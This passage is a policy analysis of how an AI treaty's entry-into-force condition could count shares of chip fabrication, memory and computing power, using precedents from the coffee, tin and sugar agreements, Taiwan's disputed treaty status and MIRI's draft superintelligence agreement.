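A broader definition that counts all foundry capacity would help China instead. TrendForce estimates that in 2024 Taiwan had about 44 percent of this capacity, China 28 percent, South Korea 12 percent, the United States 6 percent and Japan 2 percent. If entry into force required ratification by states with 80 percent of capacity, China could block the treaty, mostly because of its capacity in older processes that nobody uses for advanced AI chips.

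Another research firm, Yole Group, counts foundry capacity very differently. It gives Taiwan only 23 percent, South Korea 19 and the United States about 10, according to CRN Asia's *China could overtake Taiwan as world's biggest chip manufacturer by 2030*. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Semiconductor Foundry Landscape to Transform by 2030* puts China at 21 percent in 2024. On Yole's figures, no single state could block a treaty that needed ratification by states with 65 percent of capacity. If the threshold were 80 percent, Taiwan and China could each block it, and South Korea would fall just short of being able to.

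### Fabrication by company headquarters

TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's chips at the most advanced processes. If a treaty credited output to the country where the producer is headquartered, Taiwan could block entry into force at any threshold above 10 percent. All other countries would share the remaining 10 percent, so at a threshold of 95 percent, another country could block only if it had more than half of that.

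The location of TSMC's factories makes some difference. Handel Jones, who heads a chip research firm, told The New York Times that TSMC's Arizona site can make about 30,000 wafers a month, compared with 250,000 to 300,000 in Taiwan. He put Arizona at 10 to 12 percent of TSMC's supply, according to the Taiwanese news report *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (SETN, 2026).

If those wafers count as American, Taiwan's share of advanced fabrication falls from about 90 percent to about 80, and the United States gains about 10 points. That gain would let the United States block a treaty with a 95 percent threshold, even without counting what American companies make.

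Each measure reflects a different kind of control. The US government, unlike Taiwan's, can inspect a factory in Arizona or stop its exports. But Taiwan can influence what TSMC builds abroad. SETN reports that Taiwan's rules require overseas factories to use processes at least one generation behind those used in Taiwan. Arizona's chips also still go back to Taiwan for packaging, so a condition that counted chips where they are finished would credit most of them to Taiwan.

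### Memory and the cost of parts

In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent (shares are rounded). SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, so South Korea could block a treaty at all three thresholds. Micron is American, and its share would give the United States a veto only at the 95 percent threshold.

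Micron's share was 21 percent one quarter earlier, enough to block entry into force under an 80 percent threshold. The United States would therefore have a veto if the treaty used the first quarter of 2026 as its base period, but not if it used the second. If the treaty counted production by factory location, the United States would have almost no share, because Micron has made most of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan.

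The result changes again if the treaty counts all DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which companies build HBM. According to Counterpoint Research, Samsung and SK Hynix together had 63 percent of that market, Micron had 24 percent and China's CXMT had 10 percent. The United States could then block the treaty if entry into force required 80 percent of the market, and China could block it if the threshold were 95 percent.

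Negotiators might try to combine the steps of chip production into one measure by counting each country's share of the cost of a chip's components. Epoch AI found that memory made up 63 percent of this cost in late 2025, packaging 15 percent and logic dies 13 to 14 percent. Dividing memory by company headquarters and crediting all packaging and logic to TSMC gives South Korea about 52 percent, Taiwan 28 to 29 percent and the United States 11 percent. With a 65 percent threshold for entry into force, Taiwan would lose its veto, although almost no advanced AI chip can be finished without TSMC.

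That measure would also fluctuate with prices. The value of the DRAM market grew by 57 percent in the second quarter of 2026. When memory became scarce and expensive, South Korea's weight would rise even if it shipped no more memory than before.

| Measure | Can block at 65% | Can block at 80% | Can block at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic by location (OECD, 2025) | Taiwan | Taiwan, United States | Taiwan, United States, China, South Korea |
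| Foundries at 16 nanometers and below, by location (TrendForce, 2023) | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan, United States, South Korea, China |
| All foundries by location (TrendForce, 2024) | Taiwan | Taiwan, China | Taiwan, China, South Korea, United States |
| Fabrication at 3–5 nanometers, by headquarters (2025) | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan, perhaps one other |
| HBM by headquarters (second quarter of 2026) | South Korea | South Korea | South Korea, United States |
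| All DRAM by headquarters (second quarter of 2026) | South Korea | South Korea, United States | South Korea, United States, China |
| Component cost by headquarters (2025–26) | South Korea | South Korea, Taiwan | South Korea, Taiwan, United States |

In the first row, a fifth country might also pass 5 percent, because the OECD does not say how the remaining 8 percent divides.

In most of this table, who could block the treaty depends more on what negotiators measure than on the threshold they set. At 65 percent, only Taiwan could block it if they counted wafers, only South Korea if they counted memory, only the Netherlands if they counted EUV machines, and only the United States if they counted designs.

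For these highly concentrated steps, the exact threshold hardly affects whether the leading country can block the treaty. The treaty could not enter into force without a country that has a 90 percent share, whether the threshold was 50 or 95 percent. Naming the country in the treaty would have the same effect and be easier to understand, although its government might find that harder to accept politically.

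### Disputes over the figures

Chip capacity is harder to measure than tin, which negotiators could weigh. One reason is that companies and data providers disagree about what each factory makes. Samsung's foundry business lists processes at 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 14 nanometers, among others. One commercial database used by the OECD shows 3, 8, 9, 11 and 28 instead, and another has a third list.

One of these databases lists a single process for each factory, often the most advanced, so a factory that mostly makes older chips can count as advanced. The OECD also thinks China's true capacity is probably higher than its estimate, because Chinese companies have little reason to reveal what they can do. It concludes that commercial data are not yet good enough to answer key policy questions.

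Governments would have a strong interest in how negotiators settled these details, because a country with a 19 percent share could gain a veto at the 80 percent threshold by reclassifying one or two factories. Settling them would also require information that companies treat as secret.

### China's own chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker. Its 2026 output would have the same computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, while Nvidia's would equal 23 million H100s.

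In an annex that listed only these two companies, China would have 20.3 percent of the chips, just enough to block a treaty with an 80 percent threshold. But it would have only 3.7 percent of the computing power, too little to block even with a 95 percent threshold. A real annex would include Google, AMD and several Chinese designers, which would change both figures. Counting chips would still give the country with the weakest chips a larger share than counting computing power would.

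Some of Huawei's output also depends on foreign parts. Of the 1.5 million chips, about 510,000 use HBM that Chinese companies had stockpiled from abroad or smuggled in, and only about 240,000 use HBM made in China. The other half use a slower kind of memory, which China can make in larger amounts.

China looks stronger when measured by wafer capacity. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC, China's main foundry, would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers and below in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this forecast conservative. Based on Jones's figures for TSMC, 60,000 would be 15 to 18 percent of the two companies' combined capacity. But SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC, and many of its wafers go to products other than AI chips.

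American export controls keep SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Epoch AI expects China to have its own version only after 2030, but thinks that until about 2028 a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will limit Huawei more than the lack of these machines. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. In an optimistic scenario, it would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. That would probably be enough for China to block a treaty that needed states with 95 percent of production to join, but not one that needed 80 percent.

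### New factories in the United States and Japan

TSMC's first Arizona factory has been making 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company planned to start installing equipment in the second factory in the last quarter of 2026 and in the third in September 2027. The second should begin making 3-nanometer chips in volume in 2027. By then TSMC expects to be making 1.6-nanometer chips in Taiwan, so Arizona would still be about two generations behind.

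On 4 December 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion investment in Arizona, which could bring the total to $365 billion (Stimson, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, 2026). Formal statements by the company and the US government still put the total at $265 billion, and TSMC had not published a schedule for the new money (EconoTimes, *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion*, 2026).

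OECD figures from before this announcement already showed more advanced logic capacity planned in the United States (0.62 million wafers a month) than in Taiwan (0.47 million). The other large builders together planned 0.52 million. If all of these factories opened, Taiwan's share would fall from 45 percent to about 40 percent, and the American share would rise from 24 percent to about 29 percent. Neither country would gain or lose a veto at any of the three thresholds.

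TrendForce makes a similar forecast for the United States, 28 percent of advanced capacity by 2030, but puts Taiwan at 55 percent, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). If a treaty needed states with 80 percent of advanced capacity to join before it entered into force, the United States could block it in 2030 on TrendForce's figures, which it could not have done in 2023.

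Japan starts from a much lower base. Its foundry capacity should grow by about 10 percent a year from 2025 to 2029, helped by TSMC's site in Kumamoto and by Rapidus, a new Japanese company. The OECD's figures suggest that Japan could become one of the five largest locations for advanced logic chip production, though below China. Some planned factories, in Japan and elsewhere, may never open. The OECD cites Intel's project in Magdeburg, Germany, which data providers had expected and then had to reconsider.

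### Who can ratify for Taiwan?

Taiwan's share of chip fabrication is large enough, by most measures, to block a treaty with a producer-share condition, but Taiwan might not be able to deposit a ratification. It has its own government and laws but is not a member of the United Nations. In October 1971 the General Assembly recognized the government in Beijing as the only lawful representative of China, and the Secretary-General follows the Assembly's lead when deciding whose treaty documents to accept. In 2007 Taiwan tried to join the UN convention on discrimination against women, and the Secretary-General's office returned the document it had submitted. Taiwan later wrote the convention into its own law.

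An AI treaty might have the UN Secretary-General as its depositary and use the OECD's figures for advanced logic chips to measure producers' shares. If Taiwan could not ratify such a treaty but its output still counted toward the total, the other producers would together account for only 55 percent of production, so the treaty could not meet a threshold of 65, 80 or 95 percent.

Negotiators could instead leave Taiwan out of the table of producer shares. The United States would then have 44 percent of the remaining production, enough to block a treaty with a 65 percent threshold. China and South Korea would have about 20.5 percent each, just enough to block at 80 percent. None of the three has these vetoes when Taiwan is counted. The treaty could also start without any commitment from the place that makes most AI chips.

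China might propose a third option, counting Taiwan's factories as Chinese. By TrendForce's 2023 figures, China would then have 76 percent, so it could meet a 65 percent threshold by ratifying alone. Britain's ratification of the tin agreement in 1954 also counted for Malaya and Nigeria, but Britain governed both, whereas Beijing does not govern Taiwan and could not make TSMC obey the treaty.

### Taiwan in trade and fisheries bodies

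Governments have found ways to include Taiwan when leaving it out would have caused problems. The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits any "separate customs territory" that runs its own trade policy, whether or not it is a state. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, or Chinese Taipei for short. The WTO's Director-General, not the UN, holds the organization's treaty documents.

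Taiwan's consent can count toward a threshold at the WTO. The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures, needed acceptance by two-thirds of the members. Taiwan accepted it in 2015, and it took effect in February 2017. Taiwan's acceptance counted the same as any other member's.

Taiwan applied for this seat in 1990, but in 1992 the members of the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, agreed that it should not join before China. China joined on 11 December 2001, and Taiwan followed three weeks later. China accepted the arrangement only after it had been able to delay Taiwan's entry for years.

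Fisheries treaties use the term "fishing entity" to include Taiwan. Taiwan has one of the largest fishing fleets in the Pacific, and limits on tuna catches would do little if its boats could ignore them. The 2000 convention on tuna and similar fish in the western and central Pacific therefore lets a fishing entity agree in writing to follow its rules. Taiwan did so, and takes part in the decisions of the convention's commission as Chinese Taipei, alongside China. New Zealand is the depositary, which avoids the Secretary-General's difficulty.

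But the convention's entry condition counted only states, requiring three from the north of the region and seven from the south. A fishing entity such as Taiwan could join only after the convention had entered into force, so Taiwan's large catch gave it no power to delay or block the treaty.

Members of the commission for southern bluefin tuna found another way to include Taiwan without amending their treaty, but again only after it was in force. The treaty was open only to states, so in 2001 they created an "extended commission" with the same tasks, which Taiwan joined in 2002 through an exchange of letters. The extended commission's decisions become those of the original commission unless the original members decide otherwise.

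Arms control is a closer parallel to an AI treaty with inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had three governments as depositaries instead of the UN, and Taiwan deposited its ratification in Washington in 1970. After Taiwan lost China's seat in the International Atomic Energy Agency, the agency kept inspecting nuclear sites there under arrangements that include an agreement with the United States. Inspectors can evidently work in Taiwan even though its legal status is disputed.

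None of these precedents covers everything a chip treaty would need. The WTO has counted Taiwan's consent toward a threshold, but as one member among many. Fisheries bodies have bound Taiwan to production limits, but have not counted its production toward entry into force. An AI treaty with a share condition would have to limit Taiwan's production and also count it toward entry into force, and China would have more reason to object if the annex showed Taiwan as the one indispensable producer.

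### Taiwan and the sugar agreements

Taiwan once had a place in a commodity agreement that reflected the size of its exports. The 1968 sugar agreement gave "China (Taiwan)" a basic export tonnage of 630,000 tons a year, behind only Cuba and Australia. The UN Secretary-General was the depositary, which posed no problem because the government in Taipei still held China's seat.

By the time governments negotiated the 1977 agreement at a UN conference, Beijing held that seat. The new agreement gave Taiwan no export tonnage. Taiwan still exported sugar, but its exports now fell under the limits that importing members placed on sugar from outside the agreement, and it had no vote on those limits.

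Sugar importers could limit imports from Taiwan as a non-member because they had many other suppliers. Buyers of advanced AI chips have few other suppliers, so if the members of an AI treaty did the same, they would cut off most of their own chip supply.

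## What the record suggests for an AI treaty's entry condition

The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that proposals for an AI treaty have multiplied since 2023. Three texts are detailed enough to compare with the commodity agreements: two drafts by researchers and one convention that governments have signed. None of them makes entry into force depend on shares of chip production.

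### Entry clauses in existing texts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has the simplest entry-into-force clause. The draft treaty would ban AI systems whose training takes more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations by a chip). It would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. If Iceland and Uruguay were the first to ratify, the ban would then bind only those two states.

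In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. None of the draft's fifteen articles sets a condition for entry into force, although some deadlines run from the date the agreement takes effect. For example, members would have 120 days to move all but their smallest groups of AI chips into declared facilities.

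The omission matters less because MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. A treaty between two states can enter into force when both have consented.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states, and enters into force about three months after it has them. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists twenty-one signatories up to June 2026. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May. Ratification by Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino would be enough to bring the convention into force. Counting countries suits this kind of treaty, because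 the rights of people in Iceland don't depend on whether China joins.

Arms control treaties have often named states that must ratify before the treaty can enter into force. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and forty other states, and entered into force in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force.

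There is no sign yet of formal negotiations to limit the most capable AI models. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda when President Trump received President Xi at the White House on 24 September 2026. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but also continuing competition between the two countries. At the UN in the same week, world leaders called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed this but asked for practical solutions.

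Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, governments would write the entry clause in a hurry and want the treaty in force within weeks or months.

### Where chips resemble coffee and tin

The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated than the supply of commodities was under the agreements. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is much larger than Brazil's share of coffee or Malaysia's share of tin was then. A few ratifications could therefore bring most of the chip supply under a treaty.

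Outsiders can also do harm, much as Country N did in the coffee example. According to MIRI, a non-member could try to build superintelligence itself, attract researchers who want to escape the limits, or host work that a member has secretly moved abroad. Its companies could also undersell those of the members, which have to pay for compliance. Companies in countries that had not yet joined would see this and lobby their governments to stay out.

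States whose ratification is required for the treaty to enter into force would also have bargaining power. Bolivia won a price review panel by threatening not to ratify the tin agreement. A state that makes most of the world's AI chips could ask for far more, including trade terms or security guarantees unrelated to chips.

However, a state that could block the treaty because it controls one step of chip production would depend on other states for other steps, which would give them leverage. Bolivia could mine tin without help from Malaysia, but TSMC cannot make finished AI chips without Dutch lithography machines and Korean or American memory, and it needs American companies' designs and orders.

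### How much harm a small outsider can do

A coffee agreement could leave out a few small exporters because the damage they did was roughly proportional to their size. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger from AI depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not only on their share of the total.

Sixteen H100 chips would take an estimated two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most the MIRI draft allows for a training run. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 H100s would need a little over a day. Those 10,000 chips would provide less than 0.05 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

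The limit on training compute is deliberately low. By 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ operations, and nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in about twelve days, so a treaty covering 95 percent of chip production could still leave enough chips outside it for many prohibited training runs.

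A share condition can therefore ensure that members control most of the supply of new chips, but not that what remains outside the treaty is harmless. The treaty would need inspections, intelligence and export controls for that, whatever its entry threshold.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An agreement that raised the coffee price by half as much as exporters wanted still benefited them. But an AI treaty would be meant to prevent a catastrophe, and if one outsider caused it anyway, the members would have gained little by holding back. Abecassis, one of the MIRI researchers, compares their proposal to a defensive military coalition. The draft lets members respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, even against a state that never joined.

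A coffee exporter that stayed out of the agreement could benefit from the high price without penalty, while a government outside an AI treaty of this kind would lose access to new chips and might face harsher measures. Losing access would be a strong threat to a state that has to import chips, but would do little to deter the state that makes them.

Chip producers also have more to lose by joining than tin exporters did. Because demand for tin responds weakly to price, tin exporters could earn more by cutting supply. An AI treaty would work largely by reducing demand for chips. If limits on training led buyers to order 20 percent fewer chips and the price fell by 10 percent, producers' income would fall by 28 percent.

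The opposite could happen if demand for running existing models kept growing while the treaty capped production, as the MIRI draft would allow. Chips would become scarce and producers might profit, as coffee exporters did. But the same draft restricts research into faster chips and better ways of making them, and the leading companies earn much of their money by selling each new generation. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

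Two other features of the draft would make a chip producer hesitate. First, only members of the Executive Council can amend the agreement. The Council would start with the United States and China and could later admit other states with leverage over AI, whereas coffee and tin producers held half the votes in their agreements. Second, a state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and its larger groups of AI chips, whereas a coffee exporter could leave on 90 days' notice and keep its trees. Ratification would be close to irreversible for a state whose economy depends on chip factories, so it would bargain hard beforehand.

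New producers threaten an AI treaty less than Vietnam threatened the coffee agreements, because a newcomer to advanced chips needs lithography machines that only ASML makes. This barrier also strengthens the existing producers, since nobody can replace them quickly. Chips stay useful for several years, whereas coffee is soon consumed, so the chips an outsider already has matter as well as the new ones it can buy. A condition based only on production would not count those existing chips.

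### Alliances and the missing rival

Several governments could formally block a chip treaty, but many of their decisions would be linked to Washington's, because Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are American allies and Taiwan relies on American weapons. Coffee exporters did not depend on one another for defense in this way. If the United States wanted the treaty, the producers might join faster than one would expect from the share figures, but without its support a producers' threshold would be very difficult to meet.

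Production shares would also give too little weight to China. On most measures of advanced chip production, the treaty could enter into force without China at an 80 percent threshold. Yet Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They define advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometer or newer processes. An annex based on that definition would probably raise China's share, but it would do so by counting factories that make few AI chips.

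A second test, based on who uses computing power, deals with this better. It also fits how an AI treaty would be enforced. In the coffee agreement, importers checked on exporters by refusing coffee without certificates. With chips, producers would help police users, because inspectors would record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data center.

### The cost of a slow start

Governments in the coffee and tin agreements could wait a year or two for ratifications without the terms becoming outdated. They would have less time with an AI treaty, because the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues.

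The 1962 coffee agreement took fifteen months to enter into force definitively. If an AI treaty took as long and training efficiency tripled each year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would by then permit a model that would have taken about 4 × 10²⁴ when governments adopted the text. If the treaty took twenty-four months, as the 1975 tin agreement did, that figure would be 9 × 10²⁴.

The MIRI draft lets its technical body lower the limit immediately in an emergency, for thirty days unless the Executive Council approves a longer period, but only once the treaty is in force. A long wait for entry into force would also give governments time to hide chips before the first inspection.

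### An illustrative clause

An AI treaty could borrow the commodity agreements' two-sided test, with states that host large data centers in place of importers. In a hypothetical clause, annex A would list each participant's share of the computing power of newly made AI chips, credited to the place where factories made the logic dies. Annex B would list each participant's share of the AI computing power already installed in data centers, credited to the place where the data centers are located. Both annexes would cover the whole world, including places that may never join.

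1. The treaty enters into force definitively 30 days after participants with at least 80 percent of annex A and 80 percent of annex B have ratified it.
2. If they have not done so within nine months of adoption, the treaty enters into force provisionally on that date, provided that participants with at least 65 percent of each annex have ratified it or promised to apply it provisionally. A promise counts only if the government certifies that its laws already allow it to inspect chip factories and data centers and to control chip exports. It expires a year after the provisional start.
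3. If participants do not hold 65 percent of each annex after nine months, or fall below it later, the depositary calls a decision meeting within 30 days. Those that have ratified or made a valid promise may apply the treaty among themselves, in whole or in part, if they hold at least 65 percent of annex B. Their decision lasts one year, and they may renew it.
4. The shares in the adopted annexes apply for the first nine months. A technical secretariat then recalculates them every six months, and the new figures apply to every later test.
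5. A participant is a state, or a territory that controls its own chip production and trade and has agreed in writing to follow the treaty.

The certificate in paragraph 2 addresses a weakness in the coffee and tin agreements, which counted governments toward entry into force before they had the legal power to carry out their obligations.

Paragraph 3 sets a floor for the decision meeting, which the tin agreement did not do. The floor covers only data centers because governments that host data centers can inspect them and limit training even without chip factories. Because of the one-year limit, provisional operation lasts only as long as members keep deciding to continue it.

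Paragraph 5 is included because of Taiwan's disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow their agreement without signing it, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under an ordinary share condition, Taiwan, the largest producer, could then cooperate fully without its output counting toward the required share.

Annex A leaves out memory and packaging. A separate 80 percent test for each step in the supply chain would improve coverage but would also give the leading country at each step a veto.

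### Three tests of the clause

The tests use invented shares. Country D is the dominant producer, and U and V are rivals with most of the data centers.

| | Annex A (new chips) | Annex B (data centers) |
|---|---|---|
| Country D | 60% | 5% |
| Country U | 15% | 50% |
| Country V | 10% | 25% |
| Country K | 10% | 5% |
| Everyone else | 5% | 15% |

D can block both kinds of automatic start through annex A, and U can do so through annex B. V can block only a definitive start, because the others have 75 percent of annex B without it. U can still prevent a provisional start without V by holding back its own ratification until V is ready. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a workable pact would rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust. An entry condition that neither rival can meet without the other would add some protection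 at the start.

**D refuses.** Everyone else ratifies, so the treaty covers 40 percent of annex A and 95 percent of annex B. It can't enter into force automatically, but the decision meeting can go ahead. Members can then limit training and inspect data centers that hold nearly all the existing computing power. They can't track new chips from D's factories, so someone could buy some secretly.

D's position is weaker than a 60 percent share would normally make it, because nearly all its customers are members. If the members stopped buying, D would lose most of its sales, but they would lose more than half of their new chips. A member that made essential machines for D's factories could also withhold them, which would do similar harm to everyone. Neither side would want to carry out such threats, and a partial treaty could probably work for a year or two while they bargained. It would work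 much worse if many chip users had also stayed outside, since D could then sell to them.

**D delays for concessions.** D promises to apply the treaty provisionally and the others ratify, so the treaty begins after nine months. D then puts off ratifying. Its bargaining power is greatest just before its promise expires, a year after the treaty begins, as Bolivia's was in June 1977.

Suppose the treaty is worth 100 to the other members with D as a member and 70 without it, and that D loses 20 in sales by joining. If the treaty ended when D's promise expired, the others would be willing to pay up to 100 to keep D. Under paragraph 3 they can continue the treaty without D, so they would pay no more than 30. That still covers D's loss, so a deal is possible, but D can get much less.

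The certificate also helps because inspectors can work in D's factories while D waits for its legislature, so the delay does little harm. Governments could add a payment for lost sales that shrinks with every month a producer waits, which would give producers a reason to hurry that Bolivia did not have.

A decision meeting reduces the bargaining power of D, the dominant producer, only to the extent that a treaty without D is useful. The 70 is a guess at that usefulness. If the true figure is 20, the others would offer D as much as 80 to join.

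**A new producer appears.** D, U and V have ratified, which gives them 85 percent of annex A and exactly 80 percent of annex B. Country M, which was not in the annex, has begun making chips equal to 20 percent of the original world total. The treaty still starts on time under the adopted annexes. At the next recalculation, world output is 120 instead of 100, so the members' share falls from 85 to 70.8 percent. This is still above 65 percent, so they do not have to meet.

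If the secretariat had updated the annexes from the beginning, the three countries' ratifications would have fallen short because of something none of them did. Even with K, they would have reached only 79.2 percent. Using the adopted figures for nine months avoids this, but using them for much longer would be risky because they would go out of date, as the vote figures in the 2022 coffee agreement have.

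If M doubles its output, the members' share drops to 60.7 percent and they have to hold a meeting. The same rule would have required a meeting under the sixth tin agreement as its members' share of world production shrank. But a meeting would not stop M, so the members would still have to offer it acceptable terms or restrict trade with it. A smaller newcomer could also do serious harm without bringing the members' share below 65 percent and triggering a meeting.

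### The case for requiring producers

Following a chip from the factory is far easier than finding it later. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily locate a data center with 100,000 AI chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Under their draft, inspectors would therefore track each new chip from production to installation, and production would halt wherever they could not. Members could not impose this rule on a factory in a country that had not joined.

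Requiring producers to join before the treaty takes effect also protects the governments that join early. A state that limits its own AI companies wants to know that its rivals will not buy the chips those companies would have used. Because producers may lose sales, they have reason to insist on compensation and a vote while they still have leverage. A treaty that met their main demands at the start might hold together better than one they joined under pressure.

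If the treaty requires a particular state to ratify, it may never enter into force. The test-ban treaty is still not in force after thirty years because some of the states it names have not ratified it, and even a two-year delay would leave a chip treaty's training limits badly out of date. A decision meeting, where the states that have ratified can choose to bring the treaty into force among themselves, would largely solve this problem, but it would also weaken the pressure on a reluctant producer.

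A harder objection is that ratification by an essential state may not last. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, recall that President Trump announced in April 2019 that the United States would withdraw from the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty. An entry condition tests participation only on a single day. If the dominant producer leaves two years later, the remaining members are in the position the condition was meant to prevent, and may by then depend more on that producer's cooperation. Strict withdrawal rules reduce this risk but also make a producer less willing to join.

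### The case for starting without them

MIRI argues that an agreement can work before every country has joined. Its members would deny outsiders AI chips and the machines to make them, ban imports of their AI services, and forbid their own citizens and companies from assisting prohibited research abroad. Countries that joined would get access to the members' supervised computing clusters, and poorer ones would also get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs. Outsiders' position would worsen each year as their chips wore out or became obsolete.

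Under this plan, early members don't have to wait for the slowest government, and a country gains less by refusing to join. The pressure to join also continues after the treaty takes effect, whereas a share condition creates pressure only until then. The founding members would bear the heaviest monitoring costs at first, making it cheaper for small countries to join later.

The plan depends on who the founding members are. MIRI describes a coalition "that controls advanced chips, fabs, and cloud access" and names Taiwan and the Netherlands among the key countries. If the coalition already controls the chip factories, it includes the most important producers and is starting without only the less important ones. The argument is a good reason not to wait for a state with 2 percent of production, but it does not show that members could start without a state that has 60 percent, because they would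 then be refusing to trade with their main supplier.

Restrictions can also encourage what they are meant to prevent. American export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best foreign chips and memory, which gives them more reason to develop their own, and a permanent ban would strengthen that motive. The barriers to entry are high enough that this would take years, which may be long enough for the treaty's purposes if researchers use the time to make AI safer. But the delay is temporary, and as methods improve, outsiders would be able to do more with the chips they already have.

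Penalties do not always work either. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and sanctions did not stop it from building nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is hard to predict how well their own measures would work. Trade restrictions may be enough to persuade a country to join if it wants AI mainly for economic growth, but a government that sees superintelligence as essential to its survival could accept heavy losses to pursue it.

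Governments can combine the two methods. The Montreal Protocol had a share condition and also restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that stayed out. A chip treaty could likewise take effect only once the producers whose chips its members cannot replace have joined, and use trade restrictions to bring in the rest.
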